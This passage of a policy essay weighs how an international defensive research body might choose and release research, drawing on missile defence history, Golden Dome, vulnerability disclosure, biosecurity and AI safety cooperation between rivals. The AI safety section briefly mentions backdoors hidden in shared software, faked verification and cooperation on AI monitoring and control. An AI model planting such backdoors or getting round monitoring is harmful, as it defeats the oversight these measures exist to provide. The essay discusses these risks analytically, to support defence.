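An independent body that published its research as it went would have largely solved the first problem. Soviet scientists would have read each result at the same time as the Americans, and they would have noticed if publication stopped. Savranskaya and Blanton (2006) wonder in *The Reykjavik File* what would have happened if Gorbachev had accepted the offer. They think Washington would then have been under pressure to deliver, against fierce opposition from its own military. If a research body had already been sharing the results, nobody would have had to overcome that opposition ten years later.

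But a country that has the published designs still has to build the shield. Gorbachev told Reagan that the United States had money and could do things the Soviet Union could not. Even with the same blueprints, the Americans might have deployed a shield years before the Soviets, who would then have faced the situation in the middle row of the table.

Publication would not have solved the second problem either. If both countries had built the shield, they would have moved to the bottom row, where each can still strike first and escape unhurt. Detailed designs would also have shown each side how to get past the other's shield, which might have restored deterrence, but only by making the research useless.

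### After the treaty

The United States announced its withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2001 and in 2004 began deploying interceptors, which it said were for use against small forces such as North Korea's. Glaser and Fetter (2001), in *National Missile Defense and the Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, had argued that a limited shield would be a normal security question about feasibility and risk if states with such forces were the only concern, but that Russia and China made it more complicated.

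Russia's arsenal was ageing faster than the government could replace it. David Heiner's *Missile Defense, The Future of Arms Control, and the Three-Body Problem* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a calculation by the Russian analyst Alexander Pikayev that closely resembles the worked example. If an American first strike destroyed 80 to 90 per cent of Russia's missile silos, only 20 to 30 missiles might remain to retaliate, and Pikayev thought 250 American interceptors would probably stop them. Russian analysts also feared that a limited system could grow quickly once the sensors were in place.

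Russia abandoned the START II arms reduction treaty when the United States left the ABM Treaty. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin announced new nuclear delivery systems and presented them as a direct response to the withdrawal. He had other reasons to modernise an old arsenal, so his explanation does not prove that American missile defence was the cause. Russia and the United States also agreed on the New START treaty in 2010 without limits on missile defence. The American system is still small, with 44 interceptors, and Moscow could apparently tolerate it despite objecting to it. New START expired in February 2026, so the two countries now have no legal limits on their strategic weapons or defences.

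### Limited defences tied to cuts

Some strategists have long argued that the right kind of missile defence would make disarmament easier. Heiner traces the idea back to a disarmament panel led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer in the bomber age. He names Donald Brennan, Freeman Dyson, Alvin Weinberg, Jack Barkenbus and the arms negotiator Paul Nitze as later supporters. He restates the idea using David Goldfischer's framework of "Mutual Defense Emphasis".

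Under this framework, a treaty would allow more defences only as offensive forces shrank, with the goal of leaving very few or no offensive weapons. Defences would be ground-based, because rivals cannot tell a defensive system in space from an offensive one. Countries would share launch data, watch each other's interceptor tests, and replace multiple-warhead missiles with single-warhead ones.

Single-warhead missiles change the result of the worked example. Suppose A and B each have 100 of them, A can find all of B's, and destroying one still takes two warheads. If only A has a shield, A can destroy 50 missiles and stop 20 of the 50 that B fires back, so 30 hit A. If both have a shield that covers their missiles as well as their cities, only 80 of A's warheads get through, and they destroy 40 missiles. B fires the other 60, A's shield stops 20, and 40 hit A. Sharing the shield now strengthens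 deterrence. In either case, a first strike leaves A with no warheads in reserve.

If both countries cut their forces to 20 single-warhead missiles, the shield could stop a full first strike as well as any retaliation, and neither country could gain by attacking. The danger is greatest in between, when a shield can stop a weakened retaliation but not a full attack. Drexler's proposed switch to overwhelming defence would also have to pass through this stage.

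The most serious objection, as Heiner acknowledges, is that a country could secretly rebuild its offensive forces behind its shield. If each side had 20 missiles, a country that had hidden another 40 would have an enormous advantage. Heiner replies that countries can also break out of agreements under mutual assured destruction, and that shared data and treaty limits would make rebuilding slower and easier to see. He also cites the Oppenheimer panel's view that cheating would be either too big to hide or too small to matter. That view seems less convincing when arsenals are very small, because a few dozen hidden missiles could then matter a great deal.

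To bring in China, Heiner proposes that it pause its build-up while Russia and the United States cut their arsenals to similar levels. The first defences would protect only retaliatory forces, and defences for whole populations would come last. This order avoids the worst of the first-strike danger, but it depends on China agreeing to a plan it has shown little sign of wanting.

A research body could help with sensors and joint tests. A study by the American and Russian academies of science found that pooling sensor data doubled the efficiency of missile defence in computer simulations. But such projects have a poor record. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1998 to create a joint centre for exchanging launch data and signed a memorandum in 2000, but the centre stalled in disputes over legal and tax questions and never opened. A research body also could not make governments cut their weapons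 in step with new defences, however good its research was.

### Golden Dome

The same argument is now under way over Golden Dome, the shield President Donald Trump ordered in January 2025. It is meant to protect the United States from missile attack by any adversary, including Russia and China. CNAS's *The Golden Dome Needs a Strategy* (2026) notes that the plan abandons both the traditional limits on homeland defence and the assumption that some vulnerability is unavoidable.

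Obering (2026) argues in *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* that existing defences cannot cope with Russian and Chinese missiles, and that cheaper launches, better sensors and AI have made a layered shield far more feasible. He argues that even an imperfect shield can deter, because attackers have less reason to strike if they doubt they will succeed. Trump's order also aims to guarantee America's own second-strike capability, which would discourage a surprise attack.

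But the order also calls for ways to defeat missiles before launch. A country that could destroy many of its rival's missiles on the ground and intercept the rest would have the two abilities that make a first strike tempting in the worked example. Russian and Chinese planners would have to prepare for a first strike even if American leaders have no such plan.

A shield could have these effects even if it didn't work. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, see no prospect of an effective defence against long-range missiles for the foreseeable future. They still expect rivals to add warheads and build weapons to evade or attack the system, because of what it might one day be able to do. They also warn that trying to hit missiles just after launch would make crises faster and more automated, with more room for mistakes.

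The Pentagon has since described more modest priorities. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the general in charge is giving priority to defending against attacks by small hostile states and surprise attacks on national leaders. He put the cost at $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that fully carried out Trump's order. The first stage, due by 2028, would mainly connect existing defences, but work on interceptors in space continues, with flight tests due to begin in 2027. A modest first stage may not reassure rivals if they react to future capabilities.

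Panda suggests defending a short list of places, such as early-warning sites, command centres and submarine ports, and ruling out interceptors in space. These defences would help the United States survive an attack without doing much to stop Russian or Chinese retaliation. He admits that both countries would still object, and that point defences have trouble hitting the fastest incoming warheads. His list also includes some civilian sites, such as dams and oil refineries. Protecting a few of these would matter little to a rival with hundreds of warheads, but a long enough list would start to look like a nationwide defence.

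### A test for the body's remit

Before taking on a project, a defensive research body should ask whether the defence would protect people from attack or an attacker from retaliation. A city shield can do both with the same interceptors, so the body would also have to ask whether the shield works better against a full attack or against what a victim could still fire after being hit.

Early-warning sensors that reduce false alarms, secure communications for nuclear forces, and locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon all pass this test. They make accidents less likely or help a victim retaliate, and they do little for a country that wants to strike first. Better methods of finding submarines fail this test, even if the researchers describe them as coastal defence, because hidden submarines are often what makes retaliation certain.

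Vaccines and hardened power grids usually don't make a first strike more tempting either, because if both countries have them, they protect against a first attack as well as a counterattack. They might make it more tempting if the first attack could also destroy most of the victim's means of hitting back, since even a weak defence might then make the attacker feel safe.

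## Choosing and releasing research that helps defenders more than attackers

A project that doesn't affect nuclear deterrence can still help attackers more than defenders. Suppose engineers ask a defensive research body to build an AI tool that searches the software in power stations and hospitals for flaws. Defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it, but anyone who wants to break into a hospital's computers could use the same tool. The body has to decide whether to take on the project, what to publish and when, and what to do if the results turn out badly.

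Deciding whether to start a project matters more for an international body than for a national laboratory. A government can fund risky research and keep the results secret, but an international body would probably employ researchers from rival countries, whose governments might hear of a result soon after it appeared, even if the body decided not to publish it. If a result would be dangerous in the hands of any member, the body should probably not do the research.

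### Assessing a proposal

Jason Matheny, a former director of the American agency that funds intelligence research, has suggested some questions to ask before developing a technology. How long would a major rival need to turn it into a weapon after learning about it? How long would a terrorist group need, with the resources Al Qaeda had in the 2000s? Moulange (2025), in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, wishes that everyone building biotechnology would consider these questions. For the flaw-finding tool, both answers might be a few days, so the body would turn the project down. But the two questions don't cover what attackers could do without the tool or how much defenders would gain from it.

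Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out a fuller list in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. On the attackers' side, they ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other, and whether attackers could use it. A paper may be too hard for them to follow, or may cover only one of many steps. But some defensive knowledge is easy to use for attack. For example, a detector's design can show attackers how to avoid it.

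Publication therefore helps some attackers much more than others. Those who gain most are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". The zone is wide for a ready-made program that exploits a software flaw, since almost anyone can run one. It also extends to highly skilled attackers when the knowledge is an insight that only a handful of scientists could have had. A great power's intelligence agencies are often above the zone because they can find software flaws without help. Publishing the flaw-finding tool might then help a major rival only a little but help criminals and small states a great deal, so a body set up to calm a race between great powers also has to consider other attackers.

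On the defenders' side, Shevlane and Dafoe again ask who already has the knowledge and who could use it. They also ask how many more people would work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it would be to get it to everyone who needs it. In 2003, for example, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing locks in buildings all over the world. Research on enriching uranium is an extreme case. Publishing it in the 1960s would have made India and Pakistan better able to destroy each other's cities without helping either country build better defences, such as bunkers.

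Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, and set aside the common argument that holding back is pointless because somebody else will soon publish the same thing. This approach seems right for a research body, since other laboratories would probably copy its rules.

The framework covers deliberate misuse but not military instability or the wider benefits of open science. A project that does well on it could still make a first strike more tempting, so the body would need to check for that separately.

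### When secrecy helps

*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) compares how much disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Swire uses this comparison to reconcile computer security experts' often-repeated claim that "there is no security through obscurity" with the wartime warning that "loose lips sink ships".

| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
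| --- | --- | --- |
| **Helps defenders a lot** | Open source: publish | Information sharing: both sides gain, so the choice is difficult |
| **Helps defenders little** | Public domain: publishing changes little | Military: keep it secret |

Secrecy works best against a first attack. A hidden trap outside a military base may catch the first intruders, but those who come later will know about it. Hackers can attack a firewall or a copy of a popular program thousands of times with little effort, and they learn from every failure, so the designers' secrets do not last. *Security by Obscurity*, a post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, summarises Swire's point as being that the value of secrecy depends on how easily an attacker can probe the system.

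Swire also notes that an army knows its own soldiers and can order them to adopt a new defence, so it has little reason to publish it. Disclosure does more good when a defence has many independent users, when nobody can inform the friendly ones without informing the others, and when nobody can order them to adopt it. A body that served rival states would meet these conditions almost by definition, which is a good argument for it to publish by default.

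Swire applies the argument to designs, but not to passwords, private keys or safe combinations. A country could use a published design for a sensor network while keeping the sensors' locations secret. Because the body's purpose is to publish, it should prefer defences that still work when an attacker knows their design.

Weaknesses in particular places are harder to deal with. *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, by Shapiro and Siegel, studies when governments should release information that terrorists could use, such as the weak points of a nuclear power plant. According to Shevlane and Dafoe's summary, the answer depends on how likely it is that terrorists already know, and on whether the government can use openness to find and fix more weaknesses. Before telling everyone else that one country's power stations were vulnerable, the body would need to know that the country could repair them.

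### When both sides get the same tool

If both sides receive the flaw-finding tool at the same time, it could help attackers at first and defenders later, a pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe. In a simplified version of their model of cyberattacks, a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find a share *f* of them. Attackers find 100 × *f* flaws, and defenders miss a share 1 − *f* of those, which leaves attackers with 100 × *f* × (1 − *f*) unfixed flaws.

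Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them independently. If each side finds a tenth of the flaws, attackers have 9 they can use because defenders missed them. If a new tool lets each side find half, attackers have 25. If the tool improves until each side finds nine-tenths, the number falls back to 9.

The early rise happens because two people who each search a small part of a large program rarely look in the same place. The security researcher Eric Rescorla once argued that, for this reason, defensive searching does little good. His argument holds in the model when *f* is low. When *f* is one-tenth, attackers find 10 flaws and defenders fix only one of them, but when *f* is nine-tenths, attackers find 90 and defenders fix 81.

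Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. A wall along half a border does little good because an invader can walk round it, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful. Defenders benefit when both sides invest more, if they can eventually cover every route of attack and if they win wherever they are fully prepared.

Missile defence probably does not meet these conditions. If each interceptor has an even chance of hitting its target, about five of ten missiles will get past ten interceptors, and about fifty of a hundred will get past a hundred. Defenders cannot fill the sky with interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that defence against drone swarms may or may not meet the conditions. Defensive drones can hover, coordinate and attack several drones in turn, so they might be able to fill the space around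 whatever they are protecting.

The flaw example assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both use the same tool, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders. In the extreme case, defenders would find every flaw that attackers found. This is a reason to publish one good tool that everyone uses, rather than leave each country to build its own in secret.

It also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but programmers add them all the time. Defenders reach the safe end of the curve only if they find flaws faster than programmers create them.

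Giving defenders a head start would also help. If defenders have found 90 of 100 flaws by the time attackers have found 50, attackers hold only 5 that defenders have missed. But every government with early access to the tool could also be an attacker. The research body could avoid this problem by running the tool itself on software that makers submit, and publishing the fixes. It could release the tool later, once searches were finding few new flaws.

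### The wait for a fix to reach users

Many users are slow to install published fixes. The telecoms company Verizon's annual report on data breaches tracks how quickly organisations fix flaws on a US government list of those that attackers are known to use. According to the security company Eclypsium, the 2026 edition found that organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of these flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

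Defenders fell behind in 2025 even though they fixed more flaws. According to Security Point Break (2026), organisations proactively fixed 63.7 million instances of flaws that year, about 30 per cent more than the year before, but the number of instances in the data grew from 296 million to 527 million. IT Brew's *By the numbers* reports that the median number of listed flaws an organisation had to patch rose from 11 to 16, and quotes Verizon's warning that AI is cutting the time attackers need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours.

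This delay changes the flaw example considerably, because attackers can locate a flaw by comparing the code before and after the fix. Suppose defenders publish a fix for every flaw they find and attackers learn from all of them. On a typical machine, attackers can then use both the flaws that only they know about and the flaws whose fixes haven't been installed there.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws only attackers know | Usable flaws if users install 26% of fixes | Usable flaws if users install 90% of fixes |
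| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 9 | 16 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 62 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 76 | 18 |

When users install 90 per cent of the fixes, danger still rises and then falls as the tool improves. When they install 26 per cent, danger keeps rising, and most of it comes from flaws that have a fix users haven't installed. The arithmetic is crude because it counts every flaw as equally serious and assumes that attackers have time to exploit them all, and Verizon's figure covers a year's work on one list of flaws. But it suggests that a body that found flaws much faster than its members could install fixes might do harm.

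The body would then do better to work on software that needs fewer fixes. Code that rules out a whole class of mistakes, or comes with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification, gives attackers fewer flaws to find. Such code is slow to write and users have to replace their existing software, but attackers learn very little from it that they can use against older systems.

### Publish, delay or restrict

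Security researchers already publish dangerous results through a routine called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker in private, gives the maker time to prepare a fix, and then tells the public. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that this usually works for software because programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and it can spread automatically over the internet. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret offers little protection.

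Evidence on what happens without the private warning is mixed. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster, reach more targets and carry a higher risk of an early first attack. But according to a summary of this research on a London School of Economics blog, the total number of attacks was about the same. Attacks on fully disclosed flaws began sooner but also ended sooner, apparently because defenders responded more quickly. A private warning may therefore delay the harm without reducing it much, unless users protect themselves in the extra time.

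When the body finds a software flaw, it could publish the fix and a description of the flaw but hold back working attack code until most users have installed the fix. In December 2025 someone released such code for React2Shell, a serious flaw in a popular set of tools for building websites. SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world* reports that attackers targeted more than 50 organisations within hours, though it still favours publishing attack code. Withholding the code protects users for less time than it used to, if attackers can have an AI model write the attack from the fix.

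When the body uses coordinated disclosure, it could give one of the rivals it serves an advantage over another, a problem that private researchers can mostly ignore. If it warned an American software company several weeks early, American intelligence might also learn of the flaw while China was still exposed to it. Warning a Chinese company could likewise help Chinese intelligence. The body could limit this advantage by giving every maker the same short deadline, keeping a public record of whom it told and when, and publishing on the agreed date even if the fix was late. Some advantage would remain, because a government could still force a company at home to hand over the warning.

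Hardware flaws need a longer delay before disclosure, and one month is far too short if a flaw will last until people replace their machines. Spectre, a flaw in the design of many processors, became public before every affected processor had a remedy. Computer Architecture Today, a blog for hardware researchers, acknowledges that full disclosure brought in people who could devise remedies, but says the remedies might have come too late. Spectre proved so hard to exploit that attackers had made little use of it, but the blog warns that the next such flaw may be easier to exploit.

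Researchers can also release a result in stages, which Shevlane and Dafoe list as basic insights, detailed results, code, data, trained AI models and easy-to-use tools. Each stage helps a different group. An insight helps experts who had nearly reached it themselves, code helps people who could not have written it, and a trained model helps those who could not afford to train one.

But staged release rarely delays access for long. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students soon built and published their own version to show that the delay was futile.

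The body could also give a result to all member governments on the same day but not to the public. This would keep the rivals equal and make it harder for criminals and terrorists to get the result. It would suit results that greatly help both attackers and defenders, which fall in the top right of Swire's table. However, hospitals and small companies would have to rely on their governments to pass on what they needed, and every new member would make a leak more likely.

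### Vaccines, protective equipment and pathogen detection

Defence is much harder in biology than in software. Moulange draws on a RAND study that lists four advantages for attackers. Pathogens copy themselves and spread, while vaccines take time to make and deliver. One vial of a dangerous pathogen costs far less than billions of doses of vaccine. Attackers can choose from more than 1,500 pathogens known to infect people, and defenders have to prepare for all of them. Attackers can also keep trying until someone stops them, while a single failure to stop a pandemic could be catastrophic. Defenders' one advantage is that they have more money and equipment and can mostly work in the open.

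Moulange concludes that a tool which helps both sides equally is not good enough in biology. Attackers have other advantages, so they gain more even from a neutral tool. His example is the design of new proteins, which can help people make medicines but can also help them make a disease more harmful. Moulange's standard would rule out much of the basic research that a defensive body might otherwise want to do.

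Publishing research on how a pathogen works is even riskier when nobody knows how to stop it. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that there is still no vaccine against HIV. A finding that defenders cannot turn into a treatment or vaccine mainly helps people who want to cause harm, so the case for publishing is stronger when a treatment could follow within a reasonable time. The body could therefore develop the countermeasure first and publish what it had learned about the pathogen afterwards, or not at all. Boyd (2011), in *Protecting Sensitive Information*, argues that scientists should regard this kind of restraint as a civic duty. An employer can also require it in scientists' contracts.

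Masks, air filters and protective suits avoid most of these problems. A good filter works against many airborne pathogens, including new ones, and an attacker can learn almost nothing from its design about how to make a disease. Each vaccine works against fewer pathogens. Vaccine recipes mostly help defenders, but a country planning to use a pathogen could vaccinate its own troops first. Giving every country the recipe removes much of that advantage, at least over countries that can make the vaccine. Research that involves growing dangerous pathogens could also serve as cover for a weapons programme.

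Moulange is most enthusiastic about detection. Methods that show whether someone has engineered a pathogen, and which laboratory it came from, could deter attackers who expect retaliation. His claim that these methods offer no offensive advantage seems too strong, because an attacker with a detector can test a pathogen against it and keep changing the design until the detector no longer flags it.

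Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, an AI model that generates fake news, partly to learn how to detect it. When they used a detector to filter out the articles it could recognise, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector had many of them to train on. Shevlane and Dafoe take this as a reason not to make detectors freely available.

A research body could publish the designs of its sensors and let laboratories run samples through its detection software without giving them a copy of it. Methods for tracing a pathogen to its source would have to be more open, at least among governments, because neither a country accused of an attack nor its allies would accept a finding based on a secret method.

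### AI safety methods

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively argued in 2020 that publishing AI research would do more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws. AI misuse often exploits the way people deal with each other, which nobody can patch. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, which worked because people recognise each other by voice and will continue to do so.

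Six factors help to determine whether an AI system does more for attackers or defenders, according to Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*:

- what the system can do, in how many fields and how well
- who can use it, and how closely someone controls that use
- how easily people can modify it for other purposes
- how its developers release it and how quickly it spreads
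- what safeguards it has
- the society around it, including regulation and international tensions

A research body would have some control over all of these except the last. It could, for example, release a small model that only detects attacks on power grids instead of a general model that can also plan them. Corsi and colleagues treat the whole of society as the party to be protected. This helps in thinking about criminals and accidents, but it helps little in judging which of two rival states would gain more.

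*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four risks when rival states work together on AI safety. Joint work could make dangerous AI more capable everywhere, or help a rival catch up. It could reveal secrets about other things, such as the computer networks a country depends on. It could also give a partner the chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. Some safety methods, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, carry the first risk because they make AI more useful as well as safer.

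Bucknall and colleagues judge two areas to be better suited to cooperation than the others. One is verification, meaning ways of confirming a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. These methods do not make the system more capable. The parties can also agree in advance on exactly what an inspector may learn, as they did under the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed flights over other members' territory with sensors of a fixed resolution. The risks are that inspectors will see more in a data centre than was agreed, and that one side will build in a way of faking the result. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the methods in the open and paying outsiders to find weaknesses.

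The other area is protocols, which are agreed procedures such as a common definition of an AI incident or standards for protecting a model from theft. They mostly consist of what everyone already knows, so there is little to leak. But countries often try to shape international standards to suit their own companies, and the process can become political enough to damage the science.

Shared infrastructure is riskier because it has so many uses. A cluster of computers for safety experiments can also train a dangerous model. Testing what AI systems can do is also risky, because the techniques used to get a model to perform at its best in a test can also improve the model. Researchers found, for example, that asking models to "think step by step" made them much better at many tasks. A test for dangerous abilities also gives a rival a way to measure its progress towards them. Bucknall and colleagues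 still do not rule out work in either area. They think tests for false or biased output would reveal few secrets, and that rivals could safely compare systems for monitoring and controlling AI.

Verification and protocols are the two safest areas of AI research for rivals to share. Verification lets states check on each other, and protocols spread good practice, but neither would stop an attack. Sharing research in these areas may therefore do more to support agreements than to shift the balance between attack and defence.

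In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons. A body choosing between two AI safety projects could similarly ask whether researchers can fully explain each method without explaining how to build the system it protects.

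### Judging cases instead of technologies

A 2026 essay on The Course Correct, a blog about risks from AI and biotechnology, rejects the idea of sorting technologies into offensive and defensive. It argues there is no single offence-defence balance, because the balance depends on who is fighting, where, and what they want. A country might easily stop a neighbour seizing half its territory but find it much harder to stop the same neighbour seizing all of it.

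The essay imagines a country with two hostile neighbours. One has a strong army, and attacking with it would cost a sixth as much as defending against it. The country builds walls along its borders, which makes attack and defence cost the same. But the other neighbour has secretly stockpiled a contagious biological weapon, and has never used it for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. The walls would help contain the disease, so building them makes a biological attack more likely.

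The point is sound, though the example is contrived. *Beyond Defensive Technology* also warns that a country with better bunkers might become more willing to start wars. The Course Correct concludes that relying on defensive technology alone is naive, and that diplomacy and political institutions deserve more attention. It still supports what it calls "careful defensive steering".

A research body can accept nearly all of this criticism. It has to decide whether to publish a particular result, in what form and when, and it can name the likely attackers and defenders. It does not need to know whether AI or biotechnology favours defence in general. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, answer an older version of the criticism by defining the balance as the ratio between what an attacker needs to spend to take territory and what the defender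 has spent. That ratio always refers to a particular attack, and assessors could estimate something like it for a given hospital network or port.

Judging each case separately also has problems. The assessors in the essay would have approved the walls if they had looked only at the neighbour with the army, so they would need to consider every important pair of rivals. Members will also disagree about who the likely attacker is. A government that depends on a stock of secret software flaws can find reasons why each new fix is too dangerous to publish. A general rule in favour of publishing, with a short list of exceptions, would be easier to defend against such pressure. The body could then reserve detailed assessments for biology, powerful AI systems and anything else where a mistake would be hard to reverse.

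The body will sometimes release research that helps attackers more than defenders, and it cannot take back what people have already learned. It can still withdraw a tool that it runs on its own computers, warn users, and stop work on the next version. To do this in time, it would have to track how many users have installed each fix and whether attackers have started using its results. It would also have to track how long other researchers take to make the same discoveries. If they usually match its secret results within a month, for example, it gains little by holding them back for a year.

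## Turning published knowledge into working defences

Publishing a design does not guarantee that anyone else can build it. Suppose the research body publishes plans for a sensor that detects engineered viruses. Engineers in another country might follow every instruction and still build one that gives false alarms, because the original team had learned to ignore certain readings and never thought to write that down. This is tacit knowledge, know-how that people cannot fully put into words and mostly pass on by working together.

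Even a country that designed a weapon can lose the knowledge needed to maintain it. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (2023) describes a conversation from 1995, when Russia and the United States were preparing to give up nuclear testing permanently. An American official asked Lev Ryabev, a Russian deputy minister for atomic energy, what worried him most about maintaining Russia's warheads without tests. He answered "people," because the weapons would change in small ways over the years, and specialists who had never designed or tested one would not be able to tell which changes mattered. Russia presumably had complete drawings of its own warheads, but he didn't think they would be enough.

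A defensive research body would face this problem in every country that tried to use its results. The closest evidence on how to deal with it comes from American decisions about whether to help other countries, including rivals, keep their nuclear weapons safe.

### Coded locks for nuclear weapons

Much of this evidence concerns permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Around 1960, American inspectors visiting allied air bases in Germany and Turkey found planes ready for take-off with American nuclear weapons on board and foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry at the German base said he would shoot any pilot who tried to leave without permission, and Harold Agnew, a physicist with the inspectors, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

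The first permissive action links were three-digit combination locks. Some blocked the space where part of the firing mechanism had to go, and others broke an electrical circuit. An engineer who knows this much can design a similar lock without seeing an American warhead.

Later locks used codes of six or twelve digits and disabled the weapon after too many wrong guesses. But a thief with enough time might wire around the lock, so designers buried it deep inside the weapon and made sure that any attempt to bypass it would leave the weapon unusable. That principle is also easy to state, but to apply it an engineer has to know which parts a warhead needs in order to fire and how an intruder might reach them, and governments guard those facts closely.

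### Ding's four cases

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, asked in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) why the United States has shared nuclear safety and security technology with some countries and withheld it from others. He compared four cases using archives and interviews.

| Country and period | Technology | Contact between engineers | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
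| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | Early coded locks, simple | Little | Shared as a general idea |
| China, 1990–1999 | Modern locks, complex | Limited | Not shared |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Modern locks, complex | Very little | Not shared |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Warhead safety and security systems, complex | Extensive | Shared |

Ding's explanation is that a simple technology can be shared as an idea, while a complex one requires engineers from both countries to work closely together. The giving country fears that this will reveal how its own weapons work, and the receiving country fears a hidden weakness, such as a switch that would let the giver disable its weapons in a war. Engineers who have worked together before can more easily agree on what to leave out and how the receiving side can check what it gets. On this account, complex technology reached Russia because American and Russian engineers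 already knew each other, but it did not reach China or Pakistan, whose engineers had no comparable relationship with the Americans.

American policymakers also feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its nuclear weapons at a higher state of readiness, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025). The American armed forces had come to accept the locks partly because they could then disperse weapons in a crisis without losing control of them. So a device that makes accidents and theft less likely can also make a government more willing to keep its weapons ready to fire.

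### How American and Russian engineers worked together

Russia is the only one of the four cases in which complex technology changed hands. The contact began in 1988, before the Cold War ended, when American and Soviet teams took part in nuclear tests at each other's sites to compare ways of measuring the size of an explosion. In the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' roundtable, the Russian physicist Evgeny Avrorin recalls that the Soviet side feared the measuring cables would also pick up signals that gave away secrets. At first it could not explain the problem without disclosing those secrets. The teams then realised that they could filter out the high-frequency part of the signal, which the measurement did not need.

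In December 1992 Russian specialists visiting Los Alamos, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, asked for talks about taking warheads apart safely. While Washington considered the request, the laboratories started on less sensitive subjects, such as containers that could survive an accident. By the end of September 1993 they had 40 small projects under way with Russian colleagues, worth $500,000 in all. Paul White of Los Alamos says the trust the scientists had built by then allowed the governments to negotiate quickly. In December 1994 the governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement, which let the two countries exchange technical information on protecting warheads from accidents and theft.

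Some of the work dealt directly with the fear of hidden weaknesses. A Russian institute and Sandia, another American weapons laboratory, had each developed a system for monitoring warheads in storage. Each tested the other's system for itself and found that it worked and did much the same job as its own.

The best-known result was a solvent for high explosive. Both countries had glued explosive directly to the nuclear core of some warheads, and removing it was dangerous. Toevs (2023), who took part in the exchanges, recalls that the Americans had found that a chemical used to treat arthritis dissolved the explosive very well. They heard that the Russians had the same problem and presented a paper on the solvent at a joint meeting, and the next morning the Russians told them it was "indeed a gift".

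This knowledge was hardly tacit, since it fits in one sentence. But the Americans had to be in contact with the Russians to find out that they needed the solvent, and both sides had to have a meeting where they were allowed to discuss the subject. The first formal workshop on taking warheads apart took place in June 2000, seven and a half years after the Russians asked for help. A research body that only published papers might never learn which of its results a member needed.

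Most of the people telling these stories ran the programme and are proud of it, but they also describe its failings. The Russians believed that the United States had promised them fast computers, which never arrived. The director of one Russian institute admits that money was one of its first two motives, and another Russian participant says the unequal funding affected the whole relationship. By 2003 the budget and the list of permitted subjects were both shrinking, and disputes over legal liability delayed contracts. Eventually only annual meetings for presenting papers remained. In the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapons*, White and David Nokes of Sandia warn that many of the people who built these relationships have retired or died, and that no new generation is replacing them.

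### How much four cases can show

In all four of Ding's cases, the United States is the giver and the technology protects nuclear weapons. Only one case involves a simple technology, and only one is a success with a complex technology, so the result in either could be due to circumstances particular to that case. The complex success was with Russia in the 1990s, when the Russian government was short of money and on good terms with Washington, and Americans were frightened of what might happen to Russia's poorly guarded weapons. Good relations may have led to both the contact between engineers and the sharing of technology. Rady Ilkaev, one of the leading Russian participants, says the work went so fast partly because both countries' top leaders approved it.

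Even so, the laboratories had begun their joint projects more than a year before the governments signed the agreement, and Russian participants say the early workshops reassured their security officials. The contact probably helped, though four cases are too few to show how much.

Pakistan is weak evidence that contact was decisive, because the United States had other reasons to refuse. One was the concern about readiness. Another was that any help with Pakistan's warheads was legally awkward, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognise Pakistan as a nuclear-weapon state.

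### China

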